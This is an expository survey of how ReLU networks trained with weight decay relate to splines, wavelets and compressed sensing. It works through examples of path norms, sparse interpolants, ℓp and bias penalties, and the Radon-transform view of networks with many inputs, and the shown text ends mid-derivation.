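# How trained ReLU networks relate to splines, wavelets and compressed sensing

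## Background: ReLU networks, splines, wavelets and compressed sensing

A ReLU network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the function fits a set of data. Signal processing, the field that records, cleans and compresses sounds, images and other measurements, has older methods for the same kind of task, and three of them closely resemble ReLU networks. Splines are curves made of polynomial pieces. Wavelets are short waveforms of many widths that add up to a signal. Compressed sensing recovers a signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has entries.

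In all of this work, limited data do not determine a unique answer. Two straight segments pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), but so do the parabola 2x − x² and a curve that climbs to a million between x = 0 and x = 1 before coming back down. *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle et al., 2020) calls such a problem ill-posed, because finitely many constraints act on an object with infinitely many degrees of freedom. The same difficulty arises when the unknown is a list of numbers. The equation x1 + 2·x2 = 2 has infinitely many solutions, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.5).

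Every method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the candidates that fit the data, and the usual rule is to take the smallest by some measure of size. When the data are noisy, an exact fit would reproduce the noise, so the method instead minimises misfit + λ · size, where the positive number λ sets the balance. A small λ gives a close fit and a large λ gives a simple answer. Splines, wavelets, compressed sensing and neural networks all fit this template, but they measure size differently, and the choice of measure largely determines whether the answer is smooth, sparse or neither.

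### ReLU networks

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, t), which is zero for negative t and equal to t otherwise. A neuron takes the inputs x, forms a weighted sum w·x, subtracts a number b called the bias, applies the ReLU and multiplies the result by an output weight v:

v · max(0, w·x − b).

With one input, the neuron 3·max(0, 2x − 4) is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 6. The point where the slope changes, here x = 2 and in general b/w, is the neuron's knot. With two inputs, the knot becomes a crease, which is a line with the function flat on one side and rising at a constant rate on the other.

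A shallow network adds up the outputs of K neurons that all receive the same inputs. Many authors also add a linear part c·x + c0, called a skip connection because it carries the input past the neurons to the output. With one input, a shallow ReLU network is continuous and made of straight pieces, so it is a linear spline. A deep network passes the outputs of one layer of neurons to the next as inputs. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) describes it as a chain of two alternating steps. The first multiplies by a matrix of weights and subtracts a vector of biases, and the second applies the ReLU to every entry.

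The training loss sums the errors on the data, for instance the squared differences between the network's outputs and the targets. Weight decay adds λ times the sum of squared weights to this loss. Conventions differ on whether that sum includes the biases, and the choice can change the answer. Common practice leaves the biases out, while some of the best-known theorems include them, so Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) treat both versions side by side in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*. They never penalise the skip connection.

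Weight decay penalizes the size of a network's parameters, but the same function can have parameters of different sizes. The neurons 3·max(0, 2x − 4) and 1·max(0, 6x − 12) are the same function, yet their squared weights add up to 13 and 37. In general, the output of a neuron v·max(0, wx + b) doesn't change when w and b are multiplied by any t > 0 and v is divided by t. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) points out that any function a network can produce therefore has parameters of arbitrarily large norm. The size of the function itself can be defined as its representation cost, the smallest parameter cost at which a given type of network can produce it.

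### Splines

A spline of degree k consists of polynomials of degree at most k, one between each pair of neighbouring knots, joined so that the function and its first k − 1 derivatives are continuous. In a linear spline (k = 1), the straight pieces only have to meet. In a cubic spline (k = 3), the slopes and second derivatives of the pieces must also match, which makes the joins invisible to the eye.

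Any linear spline has the form c0 + c1·x + a1·max(0, x − τ1) + … + aK·max(0, x − τK), where the τ's are the knots and each coefficient a is the change of slope at its knot. For example, the spline that joins (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) with straight lines is x − 2·max(0, x − 1).

Kim (2023), in *Hessian Based Smoothing Splines for Manifold Learning*, counts the unknowns in cubic spline interpolation. N data points have N − 1 gaps between them, and the cubic on each gap has four coefficients, which makes 4N − 4 unknowns. Matching the value and first two derivatives of neighbouring cubics at the N − 2 interior points gives 3(N − 2) equations, and the data values give N more, which leaves two unknowns free. The natural cubic spline fixes them by setting the second derivative to zero at the two end points, and it continues as a straight line beyond them.

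The natural cubic spline is popular because, among all twice continuously differentiable interpolants of the data, it has the smallest integral of squared second derivative, ∫(f″)². To prove this, let f be the spline, let h be any other such interpolant, and let g = f − h, which is zero at every data point. Integration by parts turns ∫f″g″ into −∫f‴g′. On each gap between data points f‴ is constant, so the integral there is that constant times the change in g across the gap, which is zero. The cross term therefore vanishes, and ∫(h″)² = ∫(f″)² + ∫(g″)², which is at least ∫(f″)².

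The natural cubic spline through the three points above is 1.5x − 0.5x³ up to x = 1 and the mirror image after that. Its squared curvature is 6, compared with 8 for the parabola 2x − x². The squared curvature of the two straight segments is not finite because their slope jumps.

The ranking changes if we use the total variation of the slope, which adds up the absolute changes of slope along the curve. The slope of the segments goes from 1 to −1, a total of 2. The cubic spline's goes from 1.5 to −1.5, a total of 3, and the parabola's from 2 to −2, a total of 4. The segments, which have a corner, therefore have the smallest total variation, whereas squared curvature favours the smooth cubic spline.

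For noisy data, a smoothing spline minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ·∫(f″)². As λ shrinks to zero, the curve approaches one that passes through every point, and as λ grows, it approaches the least-squares straight line.

### Wavelets

Wavelet methods control a function's size through its coefficients, whereas spline methods use its derivatives. The oldest and simplest wavelet, which Alfréd Haar proposed in 1909, equals 1 on the first half of an interval, −1 on the second half and 0 elsewhere. The Haar basis consists of a constant function, this wavelet, and copies of it at half the width, a quarter of the width and so on, with the copies at each width placed side by side to fill the interval. These functions are perpendicular to one another, so rescaling them to unit length gives an orthonormal basis. Every signal on the interval is a weighted sum of the basis functions. The weight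 on each one is its coefficient, the integral of the signal times that basis function.

The Haar basis for four samples consists of (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. The signal (6, 6, 2, 1) has coefficients 7.5, 4.5, 0 and about 0.71 in this basis. Setting the smallest nonzero coefficient to zero gives (6, 6, 1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.5, the square of the discarded coefficient. In any orthonormal basis, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded coefficients, so the best K-term approximation keeps the K coefficients with the largest absolute values.

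Such a scheme is useful when most coefficients are already small. A Haar wavelet compares the average of a signal on two neighbouring stretches, so its coefficient is zero wherever the signal is constant. If a signal of 1,024 samples is constant except for a single jump, at most one wavelet at each of the ten widths straddles the jump. The signal is therefore sparse in the Haar basis, with at most eleven nonzero coefficients, including the one for the overall average.

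Most wavelet coefficients of a photograph are small, and the large ones cluster around edges. In *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, Candès and Wakin (2008) kept the 25,000 largest wavelet coefficients of a picture with about a million pixels and discarded the other 97.5%, with hardly any visible difference. Wavelet shrinkage applies the same idea to noisy data, where small coefficients are mostly noise.

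How fast the error falls depends on the ℓ1 norm, the sum M of the absolute values of the coefficients. The k-th largest absolute value is at most M/k, since otherwise the k largest would add up to more than M. The squares of all coefficients after the K-th therefore add up to less than M²/K, so the error of the K-term approximation is below M/√K. The number of inputs of the function does not appear in this bound. Parhi and Nowak contrast the ℓ1 norm with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which corresponds to the energy of a signal. A signal with little energy can still spread it over a vast number of small coefficients.

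A dictionary is a set of building-block functions called atoms. Parhi and Nowak count both wavelets and neurons as atoms. The Haar wavelet basis is a fixed list of atoms in which each signal has exactly one set of coefficients. The neuron dictionary has an atom for every weight vector and bias, so it is a continuum of overlapping atoms, and training has to select the atoms as well as their coefficients.

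### Compressed sensing

A digital camera records millions of pixels, and compression software then discards most of the information. Compressed sensing began with the question of whether one could measure only the information worth keeping. The founding papers are Donoho's *Compressed Sensing* (2006) and work from the same period by Candès, Romberg and Tao.

In the standard set-up an unknown vector x has d entries, and a known matrix A with m rows turns it into m measurements, y = Ax. There are fewer measurements than unknowns, m < d, so infinitely many vectors agree with y. The extra knowledge is that x is s-sparse: at most s of its entries are nonzero, though nobody knows which. (For a photograph, x would be the list of wavelet coefficients.)

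Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, start with the number of measurements needed to recover every s-sparse vector x, meaning one with at most s nonzero entries, from y = Ax. Two different s-sparse vectors must not give the same measurements. Their difference can have up to 2s nonzero entries, so any 2s columns of A must be linearly independent, which requires at least 2s rows. Some matrices with exactly 2s rows meet this condition. But finding the sparsest solution of y = Ax may require trying every possible set of s positions, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known. Basis pursuit instead finds the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

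The equation from the beginning, x1 + 2·x2 = 2, shows how minimizing the ℓ1 norm can give a solution with a zero in it. The equation is one measurement of two unknowns, and its solutions are the points (2 − 2t, t) on a line. The ℓ1 norm, |2 − 2t| + |t|, falls until t = 1 and rises afterwards, so the least ℓ1 solution is (0, 1). The squared ℓ2 norm, (2 − 2t)² + t² = 5t² − 8t + 4, is smallest at t = 0.8, so the least ℓ2 solution is (0.4, 0.8), which has no zeros.

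The geometry behind this carries over to any number of dimensions. In the plane, the points with ℓ1 norm at most r form a diamond with corners on the axes, at (±r, 0) and (0, ±r). As r grows from zero, the diamond first touches the line of solutions at a corner, (0, 1), because the line has slope −1/2 and the diamond's sides have slope 1 or −1. The corner is on an axis, so this solution has a zero entry. The points with ℓ2 norm at most r form a disc, which first touches the line where the radius is perpendicular to it, in the direction (1, 2). In general, the disc's first point of contact with a line is on an axis only if the line is parallel to one of the axes.

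In higher dimensions the corners of the ℓ1 ball are vectors with one nonzero entry, its edges are vectors with at most two, and so on. A generic flat set of solutions meets the ball at one of these low-dimensional faces, but at special angles the minimiser need not be sparse. For x1 + x2 = 2, a whole side of the diamond lies along the line, so (1, 1) has the same ℓ1 norm as (2, 0). The balls of ℓp penalties with p below 1 have sharper corners, but their sides curve inwards, so the minimisation is no longer convex.

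Basis pursuit can return a sparse vector that is not the true one. If the true vector were (2, 0), which is as sparse as (0, 1) and gives the same measurement, basis pursuit would still return (0, 1). The null space property rules this out. The null space of A is the set of vectors z with Az = 0, the changes to x that leave the measurements the same. A has the null space property of order s if, for every nonzero z in the null space and every choice of s positions, the absolute values of z on those positions add up to less than the absolute values on all the others. Chou and colleagues give the proof that this condition is necessary and sufficient for basis pursuit to recover every s-sparse vector. In the example, the null space consists of the multiples of (2, −1). The second entry is smaller in absolute value than the first, so basis pursuit recovers vectors that are nonzero only in the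 second position, but not (2, 0).

Nobody can easily check the null space property for a large matrix, and theorists usually work with a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property. It requires that A nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector:

(1 − δ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖z‖² for every s-sparse z,

with ‖·‖ the ℓ2 norm and δ a number between 0 and 1. Apply this to 2s-sparse vectors, and it follows that distances between s-sparse vectors survive the measurement. If δ for 2s-sparse vectors is below 1/√2, about 0.71, basis pursuit recovers every s-sparse vector, and with a small allowance for misfit it also copes with noise and with vectors that are only approximately sparse. In 2008 Candès and Wakin still needed δ below √2 − 1, about 0.41. The newer threshold is the best possible.

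If the entries of A are independent Gaussian random numbers, suitably scaled, then A satisfies the condition with high probability once the number of measurements m is of order s·log(d/s). The proof first shows that a random matrix almost preserves the length of any one vector, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in m, and then extends this to all sparse vectors together. The logarithm comes from the number of ways to place s nonzero entries among d positions. No method can give the same guarantee against noise and imperfect sparsity with substantially fewer measurements, so this robustness requires a logarithmic factor more than the bare minimum of 2s. The best known constructions without randomness need roughly s² measurements.

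Candès and Wakin tested the recovery on their photograph, reduced to 25,000 nonzero wavelet coefficients. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm reproduced it perfectly from 96,000 measurements, about four per nonzero coefficient. In a smaller test, they measured 60 Fourier coefficients of a sparse signal. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm recovered the signal exactly, while minimizing the ℓ2 norm gave a result that looked nothing like it.

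### Three meanings of "trained"

In theorems that compare networks with these older methods, a "trained" network can mean three things. It can be a global minimiser of the loss with weight decay, meaning that its parameters give the lowest possible sum of the loss and the weight decay penalty. It can be an interpolant of least norm, meaning that its parameters have the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data exactly. Or it can be the network that gradient descent reaches from some initial parameters by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

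A linear model is the easiest case for seeing how the penalised solution, the least-norm interpolant and the gradient descent solution are related. Suppose the model has weights x1 and x2 and must fit one data point, x1 + 2·x2 = 2. With a squared loss and a penalty λ·(x1² + x2²), the global minimiser is (2, 4)/(5 + λ). At λ = 5 this is (0.2, 0.4), which predicts 1 instead of 2. As λ goes to zero, the minimiser approaches (0.4, 0.8), the interpolant of least norm. Gradient descent with no penalty also converges to (0.4, 0.8) if it starts from (0, 0), because every step is along (1, 2). If it starts from (1, 0), it converges to (1.2, 0.4), which fits the data equally well. In general, gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss and small enough steps converges to the interpolant closest to its starting point. Chou and colleagues derive the continuous-time form of this result.

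These connections are weaker for ReLU networks. The loss is no longer convex in the parameters, so gradient descent can stall at a point that is not a global minimiser. The link between weight decay and least norm still holds in one direction. For a network of fixed size, *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* proves that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the minimisers of the penalised loss can converge only to parameters with the least norm among those with the lowest loss. In the kernel regime, where the knots barely move during training, a network behaves much like a linear model. Outside that regime, *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the endpoint of gradient descent without a penalty, in the limit of very small steps, differs from the interpolant of least norm.

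## One input, trained with weight decay: the network is a linear spline

For a shallow ReLU network with one input, mathematicians can describe every function that the network computes at a global minimiser of the loss with weight decay. These functions solve a spline problem that dates from the 1970s. The network is

f(x) = c0 + c1·x + v1·max(0, w1·x − b1) + … + vK·max(0, wK·x − bK),

and training minimises its loss on N data points plus the penalty

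(λ/2)·(v1² + w1² + … + vK² + wK²).

The factor 1/2 only makes the formulas neater. The penalty leaves out the biases and the skip connection c0 + c1·x, and both omissions affect the result.

The four data points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) illustrate most of the behavior. The single neuron 2·max(0, x − 1.5) passes through all of them. The function that connects them with straight lines, max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2), also does, but it needs two neurons.

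### From squared weights to changes of slope

Rescaling a neuron by a factor t > 0, which leaves its function unchanged, turns the sum of its squared weights into t²w² + v²/t² = (t|w| − |v|/t)² + 2|v||w|. The sum reaches its minimum, 2|v||w|, when the two rescaled weights have the same absolute value. For the neuron 3·max(0, 2x − 4), this makes both weights √6 and lowers the sum of squares from 13 to 12.

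At a global minimiser every neuron must be balanced, since rescaling an unbalanced neuron would lower the penalty without changing the fit. Parhi and Nowak call this the neural balance theorem. It holds in networks of any depth, for any unit whose activation function is homogeneous, meaning that scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. Parhi and Nowak trace an early version of the theorem's consequence for weight decay to 1998 and its rediscovery to 2015.

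After balancing, half the sum of squares equals |v1||w1| + … + |vK||wK|, which is the path norm. Training with weight decay therefore leads to the same functions as training with a penalty of λ times the path norm.

The path norm adds absolute values, whereas weight decay adds squares, so splitting a neuron into copies can affect them differently. Suppose the input weights were fixed at 1 and the penalty were the sum of squared output weights. Splitting a neuron of slope 2 into two copies of slope 1 would then reduce the penalty from 4 to 2, so a squared penalty favours spreading the slope over many neurons. The path norm is 2 before and after the split. If we rescale every input weight to 1 or −1, the path norm is the ℓ1 norm of the output weights, which is the quantity basis pursuit minimises.

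If all the knots are distinct, the path norm equals the total variation of the network's slope, often written ∫|f″|. A neuron with w > 0 has slope 0 to the left of its knot b/w and slope v·w to the right. If w < 0, the slope is v·w on the left and 0 on the right. In both cases the slope changes by v·|w| at the knot, so the neuron's second derivative is zero everywhere except for a spike (a Dirac impulse) of size v·|w| there. The second derivative of the whole network consists of K such spikes, and adding up their absolute sizes gives the path norm.

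When two neurons share a knot, their spikes add up before we take the absolute value, so the path norm can exceed the total variation. Merging the two neurons removes the excess. This works even if they face in opposite directions, because max(0, −t) = max(0, t) − t. Turning a neuron around therefore changes the function only by a linear term, which the skip connection can absorb without increasing the path norm. The representation cost of a function with finitely many knots thus equals the total variation of its slope.

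Without a skip connection, the minimum path norm needed to represent f is the larger of ∫|f″| and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|, the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the two ends. Savarese, Evron and colleagues proved this in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019). The second quantity is a lower bound because only right-facing neurons contribute to the slope at the far right, and only left-facing ones to the slope at the far left. The two end slopes therefore add up to the sum of all the products v·w, whose absolute value cannot exceed the path norm. The function f(x) = x has no knots, but its minimum path norm is 2 because the network has to build it as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). For the four data points, the two quantities are equal. Each of the two functions above starts with slope 0 and ends with slope 2, so its minimum path norm is 2 with or without a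 skip connection.

Savarese and colleagues also defined the cost of functions that no finite network can produce. It is the limit of the costs of networks that approximate the function ever more closely. Many smooth functions have a finite cost. For example, one curve is 0 up to x = 1, (x − 1)² from there to x = 2, and the straight line 2x − 3 after that. It passes through the four data points, its slope rises gradually from 0 to 2, and its cost is also 2.

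### The spline theorem

Suppose that the network has at least as many neurons as there are data points, that the penalty leaves out the biases and the skip connection, and that the loss is strictly convex, like the squared error. Then every global minimiser of the loss with weight decay computes a function f that minimises

loss on the data + λ·∫|f″|

over all functions whose slope has finite total variation, including those that no finite network can produce. At least one solution is a linear spline with at most N − 2 knots, so fewer neurons than data points are enough.

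Savarese and colleagues linked this problem to the weights of one-input networks. In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, Parhi and Nowak (2021) proved the bound on the number of neurons as part of a theorem that also covers networks with many inputs. Their bound is N minus the dimension of the space of functions with zero penalty. With one input, these functions are the straight lines c0 + c1·x, which form a two-dimensional space, so the bound is N − 2.

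The spline part of the theorem is much older than its link to networks. Jerome and Fisher (1975), in *Spline solutions to L¹ extremal problems in one and several variables*, showed that problems of this kind have spline solutions. Debarre and colleagues credit Koenker and co-workers, and Mammen and van de Geer, with proving that the function connecting the data points with straight lines is always one of the interpolants that minimize the penalty.

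The proof uses only the slopes s1, s2, … of the straight lines that join neighbouring data points. Any interpolant has average slope s1 on the first gap, s2 on the second and so on, so on each gap its slope is at or above that average somewhere and at or below it somewhere. Its total change of slope is therefore at least |s2 − s1| + |s3 − s2| + …, which is the total for the function that joins the points with straight lines. In the example the slopes are 0, 1 and 2, so every interpolant has a total change of slope of at least 2.

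When λ is above zero, the solutions no longer pass through the data. Debarre and colleagues proved that all solutions take the same values at the data inputs, and that they are the interpolants of these shifted values with the smallest weight penalty. With squared error, a skip connection and λ up to 1, the shifted values in the example are −λ/2, λ/2, 1 + λ/2 and 3 − λ/2. The slopes between them are λ, 1 and 2 − λ, so the total change in slope is 2 − 2λ, which shrinks as λ grows. At λ = 1 all three slopes are 1 and the function has no knots left. It is then the least-squares line x − 0.5, and it remains so for larger λ.

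### Many functions can tie

The four-point example has infinitely many solutions. Debarre and colleagues describe all of them with a test function called a dual certificate. In this example it is a trapezoid η that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, stays at 1 until x = 2 and falls back to 0 at x = 3. Integrating by parts twice turns ∫η·f″ into f(0) − f(1) − f(2) + f(3), which is 2 for every interpolant. Since η stays between 0 and 1, ∫|f″| is at least 2, and it equals 2 only if the slope never decreases and changes only where η = 1. The interpolants that minimize ∫|f″| are therefore all the functions through the four points whose slope rises from 0 to 2 between x = 1 and x = 2, and the average position of that rise is x = 1.5.

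One such function has nine neurons, with knots at 1.1, 1.2, …, 1.9 and a slope change of 2/9 at each. In balanced form, its squared weights add up to 4, as do those of the one-neuron and two-neuron solutions. Weight decay penalizes them equally, so it need not select the sparsest function.

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, and Debarre and colleagues each characterised the whole solution set for any data. Each data point except the first and last has a sign, which is plus if the line joining the dots bends upwards there, minus if it bends downwards, and zero if it goes straight on. Between neighbours with different signs, or next to a point with sign zero, every solution follows the straight line. Between two neighbours with plus signs, a solution can be any convex function that stays convex where it meets the pieces on either side. It never goes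 above the straight line between the two points or below the extensions of the lines on either side. Between two neighbours with minus signs, the solution is concave and these bounds are reversed.

In the example, the points (1, 0) and (2, 1) both have a plus sign. All solutions agree outside the interval from 1 to 2, and inside it their graphs fill the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1). The single-neuron solution follows the bottom two sides, and the solution that joins the dots follows the top side.

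The solution is unique exactly when no two neighbouring points share a nonzero sign. Three data points always give a unique solution, because only one of them has a sign. If there are two solutions, there are infinitely many, because any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution.

Some guarantees hold whichever solution training finds. Hanin proved that no solution is anywhere steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring data points. Suppose the data come from a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds L in absolute value, sampled without noise at m evenly spaced points. Every solution, from the sparse one to those with very many neurons, is then within 2L/m of that function at every input. No method that uses only L and the samples can improve this bound by more than a constant factor.

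Debarre and colleagues also counted the knots of the sparsest solution. A run of r neighbouring points with the same sign needs r/2 knots, rounded up. The run in the example has length 2, so it needs one knot. Adding a fifth point, (4, 6), makes the run three points long, so it needs two. If a run has an odd length of three or more, there are again infinitely many sparsest solutions. With the fifth point, for example, the middle piece can be any line through (2, 1) with a slope between 1 and 2.

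The result leads to an algorithm that finds a sparsest one-input network without gradient descent. The algorithm solves a small ℓ1 problem for the shifted data values, then builds the solution in at most two passes through the data.

In practice, trained networks reach different solutions. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons, using the squared loss and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the minimum of the training objective, 4.35, but they computed visibly different functions, and neither was the one that joins the points with straight lines.

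### Penalties that select a sparse network

*Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) replaces the path norm with the sum of |v·w|^p over all neurons, with p between 0 and 1. By the same argument about spikes, this ℓp penalty is the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute slope changes. Because p is below 1, one large slope change has a smaller penalty than several small ones with the same total. For p = 1/2, the penalty in the four-point example is √2, about 1.41, for the single neuron, 1 + 1 = 2 for the function that joins the dots, and 9·√(2/9), about 4.24, for the nine-neuron solution.

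Nakhleh and Nowak proved that, for every p between 0 and 1, every interpolant with the smallest ℓp penalty also has the smallest path norm. It therefore belongs to the set that Hanin and Debarre et al. described, and it needs at most N − 2 neurons. The ℓp penalty thus rules out some sparse functions with enormous weights that counting knots allows. With the fifth point (4, 6), for example, it rules out the network 2·max(0, x − 1.5) + 100·max(0, x − 3.99), which fits the data with two neurons, the minimum, but whose slope reaches 102 just before the last point.

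The five points also show why the solution is almost always unique. The only candidates with the smallest path norm have slope 0, then a slope u between 1 and 2 on the piece through (2, 1), then slope 3. For p = 1/2 their penalty is √u + √(3 − u), which is about 2.41 at u = 1 and u = 2 but about 2.45 at u = 1.5. In general the penalty is a strictly concave function of such slopes, so over a box of slopes it can be smallest only at a corner. Any data set therefore has finitely many candidates, and two corners with different slope changes can tie only at isolated values of p.

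Nakhleh and Nowak proved that the solution is unique for all but finitely many p, if functions with the same absolute slope changes, in any order, count as one. The five-point example needs this condition because u = 1 gives slope changes of 1 and 2, while u = 2 gives 2 and 1. These are different functions with the same penalty for every p.

How small p must be depends on the data. If the slope never changes in the same direction at more than two neighbouring data points, as in the four-point example, any p below 1 gives a sparsest interpolant. Longer runs can require a smaller p. For example, the six points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 12), (4, 33) and (5, 55) have slopes of 0, 1, 11, 21 and 22 between neighbours. The only interpolant with two knots has slope changes of 11 and 11. Another interpolant has three knots, with slope changes of 1, 20 and 1. Both have the minimum path norm, 22.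 At p = 1/2, the sum of the pth powers of the slope changes is smaller for the three-knot function (6.47 against 6.63), but at p = 0.3 it is smaller for the two-knot function (4.11 against 4.46). The two sums are equal at a p of about 0.44.

Nakhleh and Nowak proved that such a threshold exists for every data set, but computing it from their proof would require checking exponentially many corners. They leave open whether a faster method exists.

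Their result extends to networks with many inputs. There the penalty applies separately to each product of an output weight with one input weight or bias. For small enough p, the minimisers have the fewest nonzero products and at most N active neurons. In this setting they did not show that the solution is unique, or that it also has the smallest path norm.

In experiments on small synthetic data sets, ℓp networks trained with p = 0.4, 0.7 and 1 became much sparser than networks trained the ordinary way, with or without weight decay, and did so much earlier in training. On the one-input data, the network with p = 0.4 found the sparsest solution. The training algorithm solves a series of weighted ℓ1 problems, a technique from compressed sensing.

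### Penalising the biases

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, found that including the biases in weight decay also breaks the tie. After balancing, each neuron's penalty is |v|·√(w² + b²), which equals |v||w|·√(1 + (b/w)²). The neuron's knot is at τ = −b/w, so the penalty on a slope change there is its absolute size times √(1 + τ²). The representation cost becomes ∫√(1 + x²)·|f″|, which penalises the same bend more the further it is from x = 0.

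In the four-point example, the single neuron has a weight decay penalty of 2·√(1 + 1.5²), about 3.61, and the function that joins the dots has a penalty of √2 + √5, about 3.65. Because the curve √(1 + x²) bends upwards everywhere, merging two knots whose slope changes have the same sign into one knot at their average position, weighted by slope change, always lowers the penalty. If the two knots lie between the same two neighbouring data points, the merged function still fits the data.

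Boursier and Flammarion proved that, when biases are penalised, the interpolant with the smallest weight-decay penalty is unique for every data set. It has the fewest possible knots, provided that the data contain no stretch of six or more consecutive points along which the line joining the dots always bends the same way. The six points above form such a stretch. The three-knot function has a penalty of about 59.39 and the two-knot function about 59.44, so the minimiser is not the sparsest interpolant.

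The advantage of merging also depends on where the data lie. If we move the four points 100 units to the right, the difference in penalty between one neuron and two shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.0000002. The single neuron is still the solution under the theorem, but the two penalties are then nearly equal.

Classification needs no such condition on the data. The network has to output at least 1 at every input labelled +1 and at most −1 at every input labelled −1. Drabik and colleagues studied data with at least three label switches and inputs on both sides of zero. With unpenalised biases they again found infinitely many least-norm solutions in general. With penalised biases there is exactly one, and it has a single knot in each stretch of equal labels except the first and the last. No network that meets the output requirements has fewer knots.

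Boursier and Flammarion compared the two penalties by training networks of 200 neurons with λ = 10⁻³. When the biases were penalised, the trained function had two knots, the fewest that could fit the data. Without the bias penalty, the knots were scattered, one corner became almost smooth and an extra corner appeared at x = 0. When training started from small weights, both penalties gave sparse functions, because gradient descent then tends towards such functions on its own. Boursier and Flammarion say it is unclear whether the sparser function predicts better on new data.

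### Finding the global minimiser

All of these theorems describe global minimisers, which gradient descent may not find because the problem is convex in the function f but not in the weights. A straight path between two perfect fits in weight space can pass through bad fits. For example, suppose a network has two neurons. The first is √2·max(0, √2·x − 1.5·√2), which fits the four points, and the second has all its parameters set to zero. Swapping the neurons changes the parameters but not the function. Halfway between the two settings, both neurons have half the original weights and biases, and the network computes max(0, x − 1.5), which misses the third point by 0.5 and the fourth by 1.5.

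The skip connection can make the search for a minimum easier. Drabik and colleagues studied the points in parameter space that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. A method that follows gradients has no direction of improvement at such a point. They proved that every KKT point is a global minimiser for one-input classification with a skip connection. Without the skip connection, they found a counterexample with inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 and labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. It has plateaus of KKT points with objective values of 11 and 7, although the minimum is 6. Adding the skip connection removes the plateaus but leaves the minimum and the optimal functions unchanged.

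For regression, Hanin called it plausible but by no means obvious that gradient descent from random weights, with a penalty whose strength shrinks to zero during training, ends at one of the interpolants that minimize that penalty. More recently, *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studied a closely related question. It analyses gradient descent in the limit of very small steps for a one-input network that starts from large random weights, with weight decay on every parameter, including the biases.

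## Many inputs, trained with weight decay: ridge functions and the Radon transform

With one input, each neuron bends the function at a single point, so adding up the changes of slope gives the path norm. With d inputs, a neuron v·max(0, w·x − b) bends along the hyperplane w·x = b, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. The neuron's value depends only on w·x, so it is a ridge function, meaning that it varies along w and is constant in every direction perpendicular to w.

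The balancing argument carries over, so weight decay again amounts to a penalty on the path norm. The path norm is now the sum of |v|·‖w‖ over the neurons, where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the input weights. The next step of the one-input argument, which equates the path norm with the integral of the second derivative, fails. With two inputs, the neuron max(0, x1) has a path norm of 1, and its second derivative is zero except along the crease x1 = 0. Integrating the second derivative over a square of side 10 centred on the origin gives 10, the length of the crease inside the square. A square of side 100 gives 100, and the whole plane gives infinity.

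Savarese and colleagues, who settled the one-input case, conjectured that the cost with many inputs would be related to the integral of the Hessian's nuclear norm, which is the sum of the absolute curvatures at each point. For max(0, x1), this integral is again the length of the crease. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues found a quantity that does match the path norm in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019). They did this by working in a space where each hyperplane is a single point.

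### The Radon transform

A unit vector α and a number t specify the hyperplane α·x = t, which is perpendicular to α and at distance |t| from the origin. The Radon transform of a function f, which Johann Radon studied in 1917, assigns to each pair (α, t) the integral of f over that hyperplane, written Rf(α, t). With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines, and a CT scanner measures these integrals by sending X-rays through the body from many angles. For a disc of radius 1 and density 1 centered at the origin, Rf(α, t) is the chord length 2√(1 − t²) for every α when |t| ≤ 1. Since (α, t) and (−α, −t) describe the same hyperplane, Rf(α, t) = Rf(−α, −t).

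The crease of a neuron with unit-length input weight vector w and bias b corresponds to the point (w, b) in this space. A distribution of output weights a(α, t) over the space therefore describes a very wide network, and the network's path norm is the integral of |a|. The remaining problem is to recover a from the function f.

Ongie and colleagues start from the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives of f in the d coordinate directions. The Laplacian of a single neuron is zero away from its crease and has a spike all along it. The Laplacian of a network at a point x therefore adds up the weights of all the neurons whose creases pass through x:

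Δf(x) = ∫ a(α, α·x) dα.

Tomographers call this operation backprojection, and they have a formula for undoing it. It takes the Radon transform of Δf and applies a filter K, which multiplies the component of frequency ω in the variable t by |ω|^(d−1)/(2(2π)^(d−1)). The filter is needed because integrating over a hyperplane of dimension d − 1 weakens high frequencies by a factor of 1/|ω|^(d−1). Since the Radon transform of Δf is the second t-derivative of Rf, the weights are

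a = ∂²/∂t² K Rf.

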